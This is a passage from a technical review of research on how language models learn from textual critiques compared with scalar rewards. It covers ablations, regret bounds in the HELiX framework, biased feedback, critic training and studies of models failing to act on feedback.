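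Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, using step-by-step critiques. Adding one random revision per problem raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. Giving extra weight to unfamiliar correct revisions added 3.1 points. The critiques made those revisions possible, but most of the improvement appeared only when training gave them extra weight.

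Longer critiques didn't help. The average score was 47.08 with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.00 with critiques of about 2,080 tokens. The critic also didn't have to be a larger model. Qwen3-8B scored 68.13 when it criticized its own answers, almost exactly what it scored with GPT-4o's critiques. This suggests that much of the benefit came from working through the errors, which the learner could do itself, rather than from knowledge only the critic had.

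### Numbers instead of words

Feedback can improve on a single score without containing a critique. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to control ten agents in a simple game. Each model revised its program three times. In one condition it received the program's average reward per agent. In the other it also received four numbers, with definitions in words: efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the game the agents collect their rewards) and peace (how many agents are still active). Both models were told to maximize the reward in both conditions.

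Efficiency, one of the four numbers, adds no information beyond the average reward per agent. It is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of time steps, so with ten agents and 1,000 steps it is always the average reward per agent divided by 100. Any benefit must therefore come from the other three numbers and the definitions.

The benefit depended on the game. The figures below are the efficiency of the final programs, averaged over three runs.

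| Game | Model | Reward only | Reward and other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |

In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. With too few cleaners there are few apples, and with too many the losses from cleaning exceed the gains from the harvest. Both mistakes can produce the same reward, although they need opposite corrections. Gallego calls this feedback aliasing. The additional numbers distinguish the two mistakes, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. In Gathering, where agents only collect apples and can knock rivals out, the main way to improve is to stop the agents getting in each other's way. A low reward is already enough to suggest that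 correction, so the additional numbers make almost no difference.

A learner with only the reward could find the right direction by changing the number of cleaners and seeing whether the reward rises. But a change in the wrong direction uses up one of only three revisions. With the extra numbers, the learner can avoid that trial, just as it needs fewer guesses in the 64-solution task when told "the first mistake is at step 2".

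Three runs per condition are too few to measure the size of the effect. Gemini's results in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the additional numbers. Still, the pattern across the two games fits the explanation, and it suggests that a critique is likely to help when errors that need different corrections receive the same score.

### Judging and advising

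Two studies of how to train critics didn't include a verdict-only group, but they did measure separately how well a critic judges answers and how much its comments improve them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe repeated revision with three probabilities:

- $p_{\text{init}}$, the chance that the first answer is right;
- $p_{cc}$, the chance that a right answer stays right after a revision;
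- $p_{cw}$, the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one.

If $p_n$ is the chance that the answer is right after $n$ revisions, then

$$p_{n+1} = p_{cc}\,p_n + p_{cw}(1 - p_n).$$

This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. In the simulations, $p_{\text{init}}$ is 0.1. With a strong adviser ($p_{cc} = 0.9$ and $p_{cw} = 0.3$), the chance of a right answer rises to 0.36 after one revision and eventually approaches 0.75. Without advice, both probabilities equal 0.1, so every revision is a fresh attempt.

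A judge then picks an answer from all the attempts. A fairly good judge accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Without advice, only 10% of attempts are right, so 28% of the answers this judge accepts are right, since $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and $0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28$. Good advice can make up for a weaker judge. If a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 86% of the answers it accepts are right after many revisions with the strong adviser.

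The comparison depends on the judge making mistakes. With a perfect judge and no advice, 22 attempts would include a right answer about 90% of the time, and the judge would find it. An accurate verdict can replace advice when the learner can easily make many attempts and sometimes succeeds by chance.

Xie and colleagues tested the distinction on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. They first trained a critic to imitate critiques written with access to test results, then rewarded it whenever the revised program passed all the tests. A fixed model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote and revised the programs. It solved 7.88% of the problems before any revision. The table gives the critic's F1 score, which measures how accurately it separates right programs from wrong ones. The other columns are percentages of all problems.

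| Critic | Judging (F1) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After both stages | 69.1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

Imitation made the critic a better judge without raising the number of problems solved. The second stage hardly changed the critic's F1 score but raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 points. Almost two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer programs that were already correct. This is good evidence that judging and advising are distinct skills, but it doesn't prove that the advice alone produced the gain. Two critics with the same F1 score can make different mistakes, and a critic that wrongly rejects fewer correct programs will also break fewer of them.

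The improvement varied between tasks. With GPT-4o writing the programs, the trained critic raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one.

Another comparison holds the evidence fixed. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 8.97% of the problems when it revised its programs using raw test results, and 11.76% when it first wrote itself a critique based on test results. The critique could not contain new facts about the program's behaviour, so its value lay in the reasoning that connected a failed test to a fix.

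*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between judging and advising in mathematics. Training by imitation raised a critic's accuracy at judging answers to AIME 2025, a difficult contest, from 51.8% to 80.6%. Without revision, 14.4% of answers were right. Revision using the critic's feedback raised this to 14.5% before the training and only 15.0% after it. The critic often reached a correct verdict through faulty reasoning, and its suggestions tended to be vague or to repeat the question.

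A critic can also be highly accurate even when its verdicts carry no information. If 85.6% of the answers in the test were wrong, as the 14.4% success rate suggests, a critic that labeled every answer wrong would have been 85.6% accurate.

Tang and colleagues then trained the critic with the reward $R_j + \lambda R_r$. The judging reward $R_j$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The refinement reward $R_r$ is the share of eight revised answers that are correct, and it counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. With $\lambda = 0$, the critic gets no reward for useful advice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one round of revision by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

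| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| After imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then judging reward throughout | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Then judging reward, later both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two critics had the same amount of training, so the refinement reward accounts for the difference of 1.3 to 2.1 points. It probably helped the critic give better advice. But the judging reward had already produced a larger gain, of 4.6 to 7.0 points over imitation. This may be because a critic has to find the error to judge difficult answers reliably, and can then tell the learner about it. During this training, the critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

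Better verdicts could also explain much of the gain without better advice. The solver revised an answer only if the critic called it wrong, so an accurate critic had the solver retry wrong answers and keep right ones. If every AIME 2025 problem had the same 14.4% chance of success, a perfect verdict and one fresh attempt would raise accuracy to 26.7%, well above the 21.2% the best critic achieved. Real problems differ in difficulty, and a fresh attempt at a very hard one usually fails again, so the true figure would be lower. The researchers would need to give the solver each critic's verdicts without the suggestions to find out how much lower.

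## Whether feedback is tied to the reward in the learner's hypotheses

A critique can contain far more than a verdict, but it helps the learner choose only if something connects the critic's words to the reward, which the learner never sees. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, the hypotheses make this connection because each one fixes both the reward and the feedback for every action. Without it, no learner can keep its regret low. The task with 64 possible solutions shows several ways in which the connection can fail.

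### Comments that fit every hypothesis

Suppose the critic answers every attempt with "Thank you for your submission." All 64 hypotheses predict this comment, so the verifier gives them the same loss and the learner never eliminates any. It might give the right answer in the first round and then move on to another. If the solutions are equally likely, every strategy succeeds in one round out of 64 on average, and the expected regret over 1,000 rounds is about 984. A learner that sees only right-or-wrong scores has an expected regret of 31.5, because it recognizes the solution when it finds it.

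The transfer eluder dimension is infinite here, even though there are only 64 answers. The ordinary eluder dimension can count each answer only once, because trying an answer reveals its reward. With this critic, the learner learns nothing about B-C-A from trying it a hundred times, so the same answer can be counted without limit.

### Different best answers, same comments

Now suppose the critic can judge only the first two steps. It reports the first mistake it finds there, or says that it found none. Once the learner knows that the solution begins with B-D, four hypotheses remain, and all four predict the same comments on every answer. The learner has to guess the last step in every round and never finds out whether it guessed correctly.

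The table shows the expected regret of a learner with only these comments, one with only right-or-wrong scores, and one with both.

| Rounds | Comments only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 28 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 75.8 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 750.8 | 31.5 | 4.5 |

The comments are slightly better than scores at first, but worse from round 28. Together with the score they are very useful, because they determine the first two steps and the score determines the third. The critic supplies 4 of the 6 bits that identify the solution. But the transfer eluder dimension is infinite, as it was for the critic who only says thank you, so the measure doesn't distinguish between the two critics.

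The loss is unavoidable because a learner behaves the same way under two hypotheses that produce the same comments. If the solution might be B-D-A or B-D-B, any answer is wrong under at least one of them, so the learner's regrets under the two hypotheses add up to at least $T$ after $T$ rounds, and its regret under one of them is at least $T/2$.

### Comments on style

Feedback can also eliminate hypotheses without improving the learner's choices, as when a comment reveals only whether the marker is strict or lenient. If the critic comments only on whether the steps are numbered, the learner finds out what style the critic likes, but all 64 solutions remain possible.

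If the critic also gives a verdict, the comments on style do no direct harm, but they weaken the guarantee for HELiX. Its regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses the verifier can distinguish, including those that differ only in style. Twenty independent yes-or-no preferences about style would raise the bound by about 44%. The increase is small because the bound depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

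### When the true hypothesis is missing

The comments may be truthful and specific even when the learner's hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the learner assumes that step 2 is never D. That leaves it with 48 hypotheses, none of which is the true solution, B-D-A. If it only gives answers from among these hypotheses, it will fail in every round.

Scores wouldn't keep a learner with the same 48 hypotheses from failing, but detailed feedback reveals the false assumption sooner. The table shows the most wrong answers the learner can give before the feedback contradicts every hypothesis.

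| Feedback | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 48 |
| Number of the first wrong step | 6 |
| Correction of the first mistake | 2 |
| The full solution | 1 |

The learner benefits only if it checks for such a contradiction. HELiX compares each hypothesis with the best-fitting one, which may itself fit badly, so it has no direct way to test whether the true hypothesis is missing. Noisy comments also make the check harder, since even the true hypothesis will sometimes conflict with them.

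When the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, Pour and colleagues use an agnostic setting, where regret compares the learner with the best rule available to it. This makes guarantees possible, but they can be weak. All 48 hypotheses above recommend wrong answers, so a learner that fails in every round has no regret by this standard.

When a language model writes the hypotheses, some may be too vague to guide a choice. Xu and colleagues give an example from the game Battleship, "Fire a shot anywhere on the map," which is compatible with any result and rates all shots about equally. "Fire a shot along the edge of the map" favours some shots over others. In one variant of HELiX, the program breaks ties by asking for some random shots and subtracting their average score under each hypothesis, so a vague hypothesis gives no shot an advantage. This variant did better than the other versions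 of HELiX in both Battleship and Minesweeper, which suggests that vague hypotheses had hurt the other versions' performance.

### A condition under which text does not help

Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues showed when comments make learning no harder than rewards do. They don't prove a converse, which would show when comments make it no easier, but their argument also works in that direction. Suppose that for some constant $c > 0$, every pair of hypotheses $\eta, \eta'$ and every action $a$ satisfy

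$$\Delta_{\eta'}(a, \eta) \le c \, |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2.$$

The left side is the extra loss that the verifier gives $\eta$ when $\eta'$ is true. Then

$$\dim_{TE}(\mathcal{H}, \ell/c, \varepsilon) \ge \dim_E(\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{H}}, \varepsilon).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the longest sequence of actions that counts towards the eluder dimension, at some tolerance $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$.
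2. For each action in it, there are two hypotheses whose squared reward gaps on the earlier actions add up to at most $\varepsilon'^2$, but whose rewards for the current action differ by more than $\varepsilon'$.
3. By the condition, the extra losses on the earlier actions, divided by $c$, also add up to at most $\varepsilon'^2$.
4. So comments on the earlier actions would not have separated the two hypotheses either, and the whole sequence counts towards the transfer eluder dimension.

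If one hypothesis in each pair has to be the true one, the same proof works, provided that both dimensions use that restriction.

Under this condition, comments on an action can't distinguish between two hypotheses that give the action the same reward. Right-or-wrong verdicts satisfy the condition with $c = 1$, but feedback that gives the number of the first wrong step does not satisfy it for any $c$. For example, the hypotheses B-D-A and C-A-A both give the answer B-C-A a reward of 0, but "the first mistake is at step 2" rules out C-A-A.

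Comments on style also break the condition, although they don't help the learner. This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only one suitable pair of hypotheses for each pair of reward functions, and two hypotheses with the same preference about numbering are enough.

The condition concerns the verifier, so it can hold even when the critique is rich. For example, Xu and colleagues prove their faster regret rate for a squared-error verifier, which reduces each comment to an estimate of the reward. The noise in the comments adds the same amount to every hypothesis's loss, so the extra loss is exactly the squared reward gap. The two dimensions are then equal, whatever else the comments contain.

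A large $c$ weakens the conclusion. If comments reveal a reward difference of 0.1 so clearly that the wrong hypothesis gets a loss of 1, $c$ must be at least 100. The inequality then applies to a loss a hundred times smaller than the one the learner uses, so comments could still help by being more precise than scores.

### Learning the best action without the rewards

Even when the dimension is high, learning may be easy, because the dimension only limits regret from above. Suppose the 64 answers can have any rewards between 0 and 1, and the critic always truthfully says "the best answer is B-D-A." Here are two hypotheses that fit this comment:

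- B-D-A is worth 0.9 and B-C-A is worth 0;
- B-D-A is worth 0.9 and B-C-A is worth 0.8.

No number of comments will distinguish them, so the reward of B-C-A stays uncertain and the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. But the learner can answer B-D-A from the second round on and lose nothing more.

HELiX does this because of its consensus check. Without the check, an optimistic learner might keep giving B-C-A forever. The hypothesis that all 64 answers are worth 1 also fits the comment, since B-D-A would then be among the best answers, and no hypothesis is more optimistic.

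Xu and colleagues conclude that the true difficulty may lie between identifying all the rewards and identifying the best behaviour. They suggest measuring the information that feedback carries about the best action, but leave a lower bound on regret as an open problem. So the converse inequality shows only that text has no advantage by this measure of difficulty. Showing that a learner actually does no better with text requires the stronger condition that the learner could have written the text itself from its action and reward.

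### Biased comments

The guarantees for HELiX also assume unbiased feedback, which means that whichever hypothesis is true, no other fits the comments better on average:

$$\Delta_\eta(a, \eta) = 0 \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } \eta.$$

The assumption allows random mistakes. If a critic randomly names the wrong step in one comment out of ten, the true hypothesis still fits best on average. The assumption fails when the errors consistently favour a false hypothesis, whether or not the critic intends to mislead.

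Xu and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that the true hypothesis's extra loss is at most a small number $\Delta$. They state that the regret bound then gains a term that grows linearly with time, at a rate of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$. Their proof suggests that this happens because the learner must allow the true hypothesis an additional loss of $\Delta T$ over $T$ rounds to avoid discarding it. The regret bound scales with the square root of the product of this allowance and $T$, which gives $\sqrt{\Delta T \cdot T} = \sqrt{\Delta}\, T$.

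With $\Delta = 0.01$, the rate is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. The proof multiplies this rate by about 3.5 and by the square root of the dimension, so for a dimension of 9 the bound exceeds 1 per round, the most any learner can lose.

Losses of this kind can happen. Suppose one draft is worth 0.59 and another 0.50, but the critic's comments consistently imply 0.49 for the first and 0.50 for the second. With the squared-error verifier, the true hypothesis has an extra loss of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A learner that trusts the comments chooses the second draft and loses 0.09 every round, or 900 over 10,000 rounds. With an accurate score for each draft, it would have lost 0.09 only once.

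With a different verifier, a similarly small $\Delta$ can lead to a much larger loss for the learner. Suppose the solution is B-D-A, but the critic names B-C-A in 51% of its comments and B-D-A in the other 49%. If the verifier gives a loss of 1 for any mismatch, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.51 and the false one 0.49, so $\Delta$ is 0.02. A learner that acts on the better-fitting hypothesis will lose 1 in every round. This is well above the square root of $\Delta$, about 0.14, but that rate ignores the dimension, which is infinite here because the false hypothesis fits best whatever the learner does.

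The two cases differ in how closely the verifier's loss follows the reward. An extra loss of 0.01 corresponds to a reward error of 0.1 in the first case, while an extra loss of 0.02 corresponds to a reward error of 1 in the second. So a small average bias in comments is reassuring only if hypotheses that are badly wrong about the reward also fit the comments badly.

The learner's reward mapping can also be wrong, for instance when a language model scores actions under a written hypothesis. Xu and colleagues show that if the scores are off by at most $\delta$, the regret bound grows by at most $2\delta$ per round, because the learner may underrate the best action by $\delta$ and overrate another by $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this could add up to 1,000 in regret over 10,000 rounds. The consensus check also no longer guarantees zero loss when the scores contain errors.

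Biased text can therefore be worse than an unbiased score over enough rounds, even if the score is noisy. Ignoring constants, total regret from noisy scores grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so a bias that adds 0.1 regret per round leads to more total regret after 100 rounds.

### Feedback that hides the signal

Upper bounds alone can't rule out a better algorithm that avoids these losses. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for a simpler kind of feedback. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner acts, and $M$ sources each give a yes-or-no label for whether the result is better than that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of saying yes may differ from an ideal judge's, but the differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal judge's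 probability of preferring the learner's result.

For any algorithm there is a case in which the expected regret is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\right\}.$$

The $\omega$ part comes from a task with two actions. In one version, the ideal judge prefers the first action to the reference with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. In the other version, these probabilities are swapped. Every source says yes with probability 0.5, whatever it is shown. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both versions, so averaged over the two, the learner chooses the worse action half the time and loses 0.1 each time it does. Over 10,000 episodes it loses 500 on average, while the sources' errors total at most 1,000.

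Adding sources reduces the effect of random noise, the $\sqrt{K/M}$ term, but doesn't reduce $\omega$ if all the sources share the same bias. The result is also consistent with the square-root rate for biased comments. An error of 0.1 in a probability has a square of 0.01 and causes a loss of about 0.1 per episode.

The learner can do much worse than this limit if it treats biased labels as unbiased. Shi and colleagues show that a standard optimistic algorithm can then have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With one source, 10,000 episodes and $\omega = 10$, that is about 1,000, compared with about 110 for their own method, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bias shifts the standard algorithm's estimates, but its margin of error allows only for random noise, so the true values may fall outside that margin. Their method gives less weight to episodes about which the learner is very uncertain,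 because a false label could shift the estimates most there.

These results concern labels, but a critic who writes only "this is better" or "this is worse" gives the same feedback in words. So any guarantee that covers all imperfect critics must include the $\omega$ term. A more detailed critique might still reveal the bias, for example by giving reasons the learner can recognize as wrong.

### Limiting the influence of words

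One way to reduce the risk is to let comments influence the learner's choice without eliminating any hypothesis. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) does this in a system that helps a user pick a language model. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model." Another language model marks the models that fit the remark, and the program adds a bonus to their scores before choosing the next pair.

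Let $\kappa_t$ be the best model's bonus minus the largest bonus of any other model, and let $w_t$ be the width of the program's uncertainty about the chosen model. Apart from a term for uncertainty about the user's aims, the regret in round $t$ is at most

$$\max\{w_t - \kappa_t,\ 0\}.$$

If the width is 0.5, a helpful remark with $\kappa_t = 0.2$ lowers the bound to 0.3, and a misleading one with $\kappa_t = -0.2$ raises it to 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues describe the harm from misleading language as only additive. That is reassuring if bad remarks are occasional, but the harm can build up if they are repeated. If the best model leads another by 0.1 and a repeated false remark gives the other a bonus of 0.2, the program may keep preferring the wrong model and lose 0.1 every time. The bonus never falls below a small minimum, so it doesn't disappear as the user makes more comparisons.

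The researchers tested the system with adversarial, unchanging and gibberish remarks, giving it ten rounds to find the best of 37 models at AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. The model it chose scored about 79 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 72 and 59 for two methods that used only the user's preferences. In a separate test on the same contest, with model descriptions based on a different benchmark instead of bad remarks, its choice scored 100. The 21-point gap gives a rough idea of how much the bad remarks lowered the score, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

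## Whether the learner can use what the critique says

False remarks do harm when the learner believes them. But even a detailed, accurate critique that is relevant to the reward can be no more useful than a score if the learner misses most of what it contains.

### A learner that reads only the tone

Suppose the learner notices only how pleased the critic sounds. Write $s(o)$ for the tone of a critique $o$, as a number from −1 (harsh) to 1 (delighted). The learner's verifier then depends on the text only through that number:

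$$\ell(a, o, \eta) = \tilde{\ell}(a, s(o), \eta).$$

If a learner uses only the tone of a critique, each hypothesis has the same loss under any two critiques with the same tone, so the learner would behave identically if the critic sent only a scalar reward. In the task with 64 possible solutions, a learner that notices only the "sorry" in "Sorry, the first mistake is at step 2" learns no more than it would from a reward of 0.

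If the critic sounds pleased exactly when the answer is right, the tone of the first reply carries 0.12 bits, the same as a right-or-wrong reward. If the learner misjudges the tone one time in ten, it gets only about 0.04 bits. A learner that understands none of the critique keeps all 64 hypotheses, so the text is less useful to it than a score.

Tone can also carry more information than a right-or-wrong reward, though it still gives the learner only a score. If a critic sounds more disappointed the earlier the first mistake comes, the tone alone reveals where that mistake is, which provides 1.06 bits of information.

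### Near-ideal feedback

Language models clearly respond to more than the tone of feedback, but they often improve less than good feedback would allow. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this shortfall under favourable conditions. A solver model answered a question, and if it was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer, all the solver's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, the full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback contained it.

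The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Claude with extended thinking started at about 50% accuracy and the others at 20–35%. After ten rounds of detailed critiques, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3%, compared with 46.7% when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" Detailed critiques raised the three Llama models' accuracy above that baseline by 27 to 33 points on AIME and by 7 to 13 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so the solvers were evidently using some of the critiques' content.

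But the models didn't use all of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of an ideal solver that acted on all of it, allowing for cases where the feedback was faulty. Even the best models scored 15–25% below this estimate on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

Some solvers made poor use of even a right-or-wrong verdict. GPQA questions have four options, so a simple program that crossed off each wrong one would succeed by its fourth attempt with only a score as feedback. Llama-4-Maverick had ten attempts and reached 85.9%. On other multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told in words that they were wrong.

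The researchers then tried to enforce the verdict by filtering the model's answers. In each round, they had the model generate 25 answers, discarded those it had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy, though not to the ceiling. Making the model's output more random in each round did little by itself.

To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. It attributed most of the errors to a failure to act on clear and accurate feedback: all of those on AIME, 86–100% on GPQA, about 72% on a trivia test and about 64% on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test. It attributed most of the others to the feedback itself. The AIME and GPQA figures are based on few problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

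Jiang and colleagues call these failures "resistance", but some may be due to a lack of skill. One task required multiplication under hexadecimal rules, and no solver exceeded 20% on it. A model might correctly interpret feedback that its third partial product is wrong and then miscalculate it again.

They also tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- **Overconfidence.** The probability a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict its final accuracy.
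- **Familiarity.** Models weren't consistently more or less stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- **Long reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly more likely to produce resistance.
- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

These solvers are now old. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested a large and a small model on the easier task of fixing a fault that a user had pointed out. The table shows how often each model fixed the fault, in percent.

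| Test | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Large | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted faults | Small | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| More natural examples | Large | 70 | 89 |
| More natural examples | Small | 26 | 53 |

The small model gained more from the feedback but failed to fix about half of the faults in the natural examples, even when the feedback named them. *RefineBench* (2025) likewise found that smaller open-weight models couldn't reliably improve their answers even with guidance.

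Models can also ignore text that would be easy to use, so ability doesn't fully explain the failures. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37–50%. The researchers conclude that agents don't adjust to useful information they weren't expecting. Some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating.

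### Swapped critiques and "try again"

One way to test whether the learner uses more than a critique's verdict is to give it the verdict alone. Another is to give it a critique written for a different answer. If the learner improves as much as it does with the correct critique, it isn't using the specific content. If it does worse than it would without feedback, it is probably following advice that doesn't apply.

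*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) ran this test on a model that looked for lies in conversations and received feedback from GPT-4. Shuffling the feedback between examples significantly reduced performance. Replacing it with the words "No feedback." also reduced performance, though a slight gain over the first answers remained. Most of the benefit therefore came from content that fitted the example.

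The result was different in *iFlip* (2026), where a model edits a text until a classifier assigns it a different label. Compared with no feedback, random feedback raised the success rate in three of four tasks, in one case from 50.8% to 67.2%, and lowered it by 1.4 points in the fourth. Without the random condition, a researcher might have credited such a gain to the content of the feedback.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the effect of true content from the effect of seeing a failed program in small code-writing models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It tested 290 pairs of a model and a programming problem on which all eight earlier attempts had failed. The models wrote four new programs in each condition.

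| What the model saw | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 26 |
| The problem and a failed program | 8 |
| The same, with generic comments | 11 |
| The same, with true facts from running the program | 26 |

The learner solved 15 more pairs with the true facts than with generic comments in the same format. But the facts only made up for the harm of showing the failed program, and a fresh start worked just as well. The advantage over generic comments reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be robust.

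Showing a model a failed attempt can do harm because a model tends to copy what it has just read. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools and found that they often repeated a call they had just seen fail. Replacing the failed call with a short diagnosis helped, but the paper concludes that the diagnosis wasn't the main reason. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from removing the failed call, so the model could no longer copy it.

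A later study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), found no advantage for true error information. On 40 hard pairs, the models solved 10 with information about typical errors and 12 with a placebo that kept the format but removed the content. A model trained on errors matched to the right tasks solved 8 pairs, compared with 10 after training on shuffled errors and 8 with no such training. These numbers are too small to show that the conditions are equivalent, and İşcan doesn't claim that they are.

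Larger models can also improve without using the details of the feedback. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied a method in which a language model rewrites its own instructions after reading feedback on its answers. They put wrong reference answers into the feedback and found no significant loss of accuracy on three sets of questions, though leaving out the reference answers did hurt accuracy on one set. The researchers think the feedback mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or not answering "unknown", which a model can learn even when the reference answers are wrong. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

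Extra detail in a critique can even lower the quality of the revision. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, asked models to revise translations after reading critiques with the same score, main issue and recommendation but different amounts of supporting detail. An automatic measure rated the original translations 83.46 on average. Revisions averaged 83.30 after short critiques and 80.67 after detailed ones, and those made after short critiques scored higher in all 42 combinations of model and language direction. A second attempt without feedback slightly improved on the originals. The critics were fairly small models with no reference translation, so some of the extra detail may have been wrong. A critique can also lead a model to change parts of a good translation that were already fine.

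A swapped or false critique can leave the learner worse off than no critique. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares accurate, misleading and missing feedback for agents that use tools, and finds that the risk is greatest when misleading feedback keeps redirecting an agent so that it never recovers. This harm to performance does show that the agent is responding to what the feedback says.

The simplest control is a fixed phrase. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning with feedback such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer. Accuracy over several attempts rose by up to 14%. Because the phrase appears only after wrong answers, it carries the same information as a score of 0. Gains from training on critiques can therefore be credited to the critiques' content only if they exceed the gains from training on "try again".

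### Training a model to use feedback

Most of these tests used models that had not been trained specifically to use critiques. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from whole critiques to a single number.

At the end that keeps whole critiques, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. They collect responses and the comments each one received, then train the model to produce a response from the instruction and the comment together. A user can later ask for a response that would earn a particular comment, such as "correct and efficient". With ideal training, the probability of response $o$ to instruction $x$, given comment $c$, is

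$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p_{\text{env}}$ is the chance that the response earns that comment. Suppose the original model writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and that A earns the praise with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Both products are 0.09, so when the user asks for that praise, the trained model writes B half the time.

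In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this method matched or beat two methods that learn from scores, including GRPO, without converting comments into numbers. But their theory doesn't imply that learning from comments is better than learning from scores. They prove that, for any fixed praise $c^+$, the ideal policy maximizes the scalar reward $\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the feedback is only a reliable verdict of right or wrong, the method reduces to maximizing an ordinary reward.

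The feedback-conditional policy may have an advantage because each comment defines a different reward, and one model learns them all. A scorer might give 0.8 both to a response that is "redundant but correct" and to one that is "compact but has many typos". The policy distinguishes the two, and might combine their strengths when a user asks for something compact and correct. To show that this distinction is the source of any improvement, researchers would have to train the same model on verdicts alone or on shuffled comments and compare the results.

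*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* deals with a different problem, that critiques are often available in training but not when people use the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second answer, written after a critique, but hardly improved the first. The paper points out that this training objective would still make sense if meaningless text replaced the critiques, so nothing in it forces the model to use them. It proposes two alternatives:

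- **Self-distillation.** The model answers, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes good second answers more likely as first answers, without the critique.
- **Feedback modelling.** The model learns to predict the critique itself, so even a failed attempt teaches it something. It can also write its own critiques later.

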